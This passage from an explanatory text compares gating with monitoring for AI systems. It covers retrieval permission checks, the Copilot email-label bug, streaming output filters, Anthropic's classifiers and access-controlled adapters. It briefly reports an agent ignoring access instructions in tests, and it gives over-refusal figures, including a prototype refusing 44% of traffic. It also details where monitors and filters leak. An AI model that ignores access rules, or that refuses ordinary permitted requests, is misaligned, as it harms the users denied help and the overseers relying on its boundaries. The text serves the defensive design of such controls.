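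By the same criteria, the customer-service company should gate emails that contain a customer's record. It could merely monitor the agent's replies for politeness, because politeness is hard to define in a rule and an apology can usually make up for a rude reply. Holding every reply to check its tone would delay thousands of customers to prevent a minor harm.

The criteria come from reasoning and earlier research, and Koch has not tested them on working agents. They can also conflict. The email to a customer's new address cannot be undone, which favours a gate, but the gate lacks the information to decide the case, which favours review. A review on Friday would not recover the address if the recipient was an impostor. The company would do better to verify the customer first, refer the case to a person, or keep the agent from sending such emails.

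When a rule is vague, the company should therefore choose monitoring only if it can also tolerate whatever happens before somebody reads the log. It could let the agent correct the spelling of customers' names and review the changes once a week, as long as it keeps the old versions. Weekly review would not be enough for an export of the whole database, even if nobody has written a precise rule for when an export is legitimate.

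## Gating what AI systems read and write

The customer-service agent can leak a record without sending an email, running a script or calling any other tool, because its answer to a question can include the customer's address.

A gate can hold a tool call, examine it and refuse it as a whole. But a language model produces a reply as a series of *tokens*, which are words or word fragments, and each may be harmless by itself. "14", "Elm" and "Street" all appear in permitted replies, but together they can disclose someone's address, and rollback cannot undo that disclosure.

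The company can put a gate before information reaches the model, or before the model's words reach a reader.

### From a file to an answer

Many companies connect a language model to their documents through a *retrieval system*, which finds files relevant to a question and gives them to the model. Suppose the company sets one up for its staff, and the files include a memo about closing the warehouse, which only directors may read. The memo could reach a clerk in four steps:

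1. An indexing program copies the memo, cuts the copy into passages and stores them in a search index.
2. A clerk asks a question, and the retrieval software searches the index for the passages that match it best.
3. The software puts those passages into the model's *context*, the text the model works from, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the clerk reads it.

The company could check the clerk's permissions at step 2, so that the search covers only files the clerk may open. This is a gate on the data, because the memo never enters the context and so cannot influence the answer, no matter how the clerk words the question or how badly the model behaves.

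Or the company could let the memo in and instruct the model to discuss it only with directors. The model can ignore that instruction, as the agent with the merger plans did in the FORGE tests, so the instruction isn't a gate. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues study how reliably models follow such rules and warn that a model may seem to respect access boundaries but fail on real data or detailed policies. One remedy they examine is to decide permission separately from writing the answer. This creates a decision point, which becomes part of a gate if the answer has to wait for the decision.

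A third option is to filter the answer before the clerk sees it. The filter is a gate because it can withhold an answer, but it checks only the answer's text. Suppose the clerk asks whether to sign a two-year lease on a flat near the warehouse, and the assistant recommends a shorter one. The memo may have shaped that advice, but nothing in the text would cause the filter to withhold it. Such influence is an information-flow violation, which a check on a single answer cannot reliably detect.

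| Control | Does the model read the memo? | What the control can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check before retrieval | No | The memo's entry into the context |
| Instruction to the model | Yes | Nothing |
| Filter on the answer | Yes | An answer that it recognises as revealing |

The permission check has to use the clerk's permissions. The retrieval software can usually read every file, so checking its own permissions instead would make it a confused deputy.

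The index can also be out of date. If the memo's owner removes a director's access at 10:00 and the index copies the new permissions at midnight, the director can still get passages from the memo for 14 hours. Deleting the memo may not help either. Microsoft warns developers who use its Azure search service that deleting a source file doesn't automatically delete its passages from the index, where they may remain searchable. The company could check current permissions in the file store for every question, which is slower but avoids relying on an old copy.

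It also matters whether the software checks permissions before or after it searches. Suppose it fetches the five best matches from the whole index, then removes those the clerk isn't allowed to read. If it removes all five, the clerk may guess from the empty result that restricted files discuss the subject.

### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

A company may want to keep a document from its AI assistant even when the person asking is allowed to read it. In Microsoft 365, administrators can label emails as confidential and set a policy that excludes those emails from Copilot.

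In early 2026, this exclusion failed in two folders. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the bug was discovered on 21 January and did not affect inboxes. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* notes that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February but has not disclosed how many organisations the bug affected.

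Microsoft told ITPro that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It also acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails. Knutsson writes that the bug bypassed companies' data-loss-prevention policies.

These accounts are compatible. The gate on users worked, since Copilot returned emails that the users had written themselves. The policy on Copilot still existed, but the code did not apply it in two folders. Saltzer and Schroeder would have called this a failure of complete mediation. This failure differs from the 2025 gap in Copilot's audit log, which hid a file's use from auditors but did not cause that use.

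The harm was probably limited, because users received summaries of their own emails. But a summary may not carry the original's label, so a user could forward it without any warning that it was confidential.

A label prevents nothing unless a gate checks it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" without any Copilot rule that uses the label. He advises them to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a rule covers Copilot. Even then, he says, information can leak through citations, titles and files that users upload with their prompts. The title "Warehouse closure, final plan", for example, would reveal most of a memo's content.

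Rules that exclude labelled files still admit sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a control that would keep such files and emails out of answers from Cowork, another of its AI tools. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. The control would exclude only items already classified as sensitive, so a sensitive file that the classification missed could still get through. Admitting only files that somebody had cleared would avoid this, but the assistant could then read far fewer files.

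### Words that appear as the model writes them

Chat programs usually *stream* an answer, showing the words as the model generates them. Readers don't have to wait for the whole answer, but every word on the screen has already been disclosed. Like a guardrail that runs in parallel with an agent, a filter that checks the answer as it streams can stop only what comes next.

Suppose a model writes v = 100 tokens a second, and a filter takes L = 0.5 seconds to reach a verdict. By the time the filter objects, the reader has received another:

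v × L = 100 × 0.5 = 50 tokens

That is enough to reveal a password. The software can prevent this by holding back the latest 50 tokens, so that each one reaches the reader half a second after the model writes it. The answer starts and ends half a second late but streams at the usual speed. The software must also wait for the filter's approval before releasing anything, because if it released each token after half a second regardless, one slow check could let the password through.

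This calculation assumes that the filter can recognise the password from its first token. If it needs the first k tokens, the software has to hold the first one until the filter has judged the k-th. For a password that the filter recognises only at its twelfth token, the delay is:

L + (k − 1) ÷ v = 0.5 + 11 ÷ 100 = 0.61 seconds

If the forbidden content is spread over the whole answer, the software may have to hold the whole answer before releasing any of it. A 1,000-token answer would take ten seconds to write, and the reader would see nothing until the filter finished about half a second later. F5, a security vendor, describes a service that sends the client no output until the process is complete. Filtering the whole answer would still miss a secret spread over several answers unless the filter stores the earlier ones.

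Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers developers two ways to filter an AI system's answers, described in its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default synchronous mode holds each chunk of an answer until the scan is complete. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks only later chunks if it finds a violation. The same filter therefore gates every chunk in synchronous mode, but in asynchronous mode the reader may see a violation before the filter detects it. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because it cannot mask text the reader already has.

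Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for OpenAI's models on Azure. In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of it. That is about 250 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which is several times the length of a password.

In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The first words reach the user before the filter has checked them, and the stream ends when the filter recognises protected text. Microsoft recommends that developers then remove the offending text from the screen. This may help if the user hasn't read it yet, but it doesn't delete any copy a program has already saved.

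Asynchronous mode still makes sense where briefly showing forbidden text would do little damage. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing, and recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. When Microsoft (2023) announced the feature, customers had to apply to use it. They can now turn it on themselves if they have permission to change the filter's settings.

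Developers also have to choose how much text to check at once. In AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default interval is 50 characters, which is shorter than many sentences. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a tool that connects applications to Amazon's filter, uses 50 tokens as its example. Smaller chunks allow quicker refusals but require more calls to the filter. They also give the filter less context, and a filter that checks each chunk separately could miss an address split between two.

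Kong's tool checks only the input by default. If the company installed it without changing that setting, it would have no gate on the answers.

### Classifiers that score every answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from giving detailed help with weapons, including chemical ones. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both kinds, which the researchers use to train the classifiers.

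One classifier checks the user's message. Another scores the answer at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software stops the stream.

The classifier scores each new token together with all the earlier ones, so it can detect harm that builds up over many permitted words. It may also stop an answer before the most harmful part, but it cannot take back words the software has already displayed.

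The threshold determines how many harmless requests the system refuses. An early prototype, which the researchers tuned heavily towards safety, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

A correct verdict from the decision point can still fail to block an answer if the enforcement point acts on it too late. While testing the prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. At 100 tokens a second, that is another 1.3 seconds of text.

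*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's successor, whose classifier judges an answer together with the question that prompted it. In Gallo's terms, this is a finer observation, because the question may reveal whether an instruction such as "heat the second mixture gently" comes from a recipe or from something dangerous.

Reading both sides with a large classifier is expensive, so the new system starts with a *probe*, a simple formula that computes a score from the numbers inside the model as it writes:

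p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of those internal numbers, W and b are values fixed during training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

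The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, a specially trained language model. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually leads to extra computation instead of a refusal. The software has to hold the text while the second classifier runs, or the reader will see it before the check finishes, as in the password example.

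The researchers compared four versions:

| System | Computation, relative to the older system | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version refuses slightly more queries than the previous version but uses about an eighth of the computation. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would take roughly 1% more computation.

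Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But the table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, which makes the reduction a little under a third.

The 0.05% comes from a month-long *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a kind of test that usually works like SELinux's permissive mode. The figure counts every query the system flagged, including any that were harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. Still, at 0.05%, a service with ten million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them.

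OpenAI also uses small classifiers to select content for a slower model to assess, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. The slower model sometimes runs asynchronously to avoid delays. In those cases it only monitors the answers, because the reader may receive the text before the assessment is finished.

### Data inside the weights

A retrieval system keeps documents outside the model, so a gate can check each request for them. Training a model on the documents removes that opportunity.

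During training, a program adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the training text better. Suppose the company trains a model on all its customer records. The weights contain no separate entry for Ben that a gate could block, as it could block his record in a database, and every question runs through the same weights. If Ann asks a question that would lead the model to produce Ben's address, the company can rely only on the model to withhold it or on a filter to catch it in the answer.

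*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing up a model's weights after training is impractical, because engineers can hardly separate restricted knowledge from general abilities without damaging the model. For an ordinary shared model, the decision whether to train on a record is therefore the last reliable gate on access to it.

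Some researchers have tried to keep the knowledge separate from the start. An *adapter* is a small set of additional weights that engineers can train on new data without changing the original model:

Wₖ = W₀ + ΔWₖ

A company could give each permission level its own adapter, a set of changes to a shared model's weights. It could train the directors' adapter on a warehouse memo and load that adapter only when a director asks a question. If neither the shared model nor the clerks' adapter has learned from the memo, no prompt can make the clerks' version reveal it. The software that loads the adapters is then a gate, and nobody has to judge the answers. *Permissioned LLMs*, by Jayaraman and colleagues and discussed in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, describes a similar method that trains models on data divided by domain, such as finance.

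Separate adapters also make it easier to remove data. If the company has to delete the memo, it can retrain only the adapter that was trained on that memo. *AdapterSwap*, by Fleshman and Van Durme, addresses both data removal and access control, according to its full title in the references of *Permit* (2026).

However, permissions rarely form a strict hierarchy. With n groups of restricted documents, users could hold up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of permissions, which is 1,023 for ten groups. The company would have to train an adapter for each combination in use, or load several adapters at once, which may not work well together.

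*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* proposes avoiding the extra training by using one model for every permission level and adjusting its internal activations according to the user's permissions. *Permit* also intervenes in the model's internal representations. This is more flexible than loading separate adapters, but its guarantee is weaker. The model can still contain restricted information, so protection depends on the adjustment working for whatever prompt somebody tries, and tests can support that only for the prompts they include. With separate adapters, the guarantee covers every prompt, provided that nobody puts a document in the wrong training set.

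A company would probably do better to keep customer records out of training data and have the model retrieve them from a database. The database can apply a change in permissions immediately, and it can be updated when a customer's address changes.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer's classifiers, permission checks and logs apply only while the developer, or someone who cooperates with it, runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a copy without the developer's filters or logging.

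The developer receives no notification of what the copy does, so the copy's actions are not even what Basin and colleagues call "only-observable", meaning that a system can see them but not prevent them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer usually cannot see whether they occur.

Release is therefore the developer's last gate. Before publishing a model, the developer can leave dangerous or private data out of training, test the model, and decide whether to release it. Afterwards, taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't retrieve existing copies. Anthropic can replace a faulty classifier on its own servers for every user, but when the developer of a published model offers a corrected version, people can keep running the old one.

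Other organisations can still gate the copies they run, though this has no effect on copies elsewhere. For example, a hosting company can filter the answers it sends to its customers, and a business can put a reference monitor in front of its agent's tools.

A published model could even make gating easier for the customer-service company. If the company ran the model on its own machines, it would no longer have to exempt the connection to an outside provider from its network gate.
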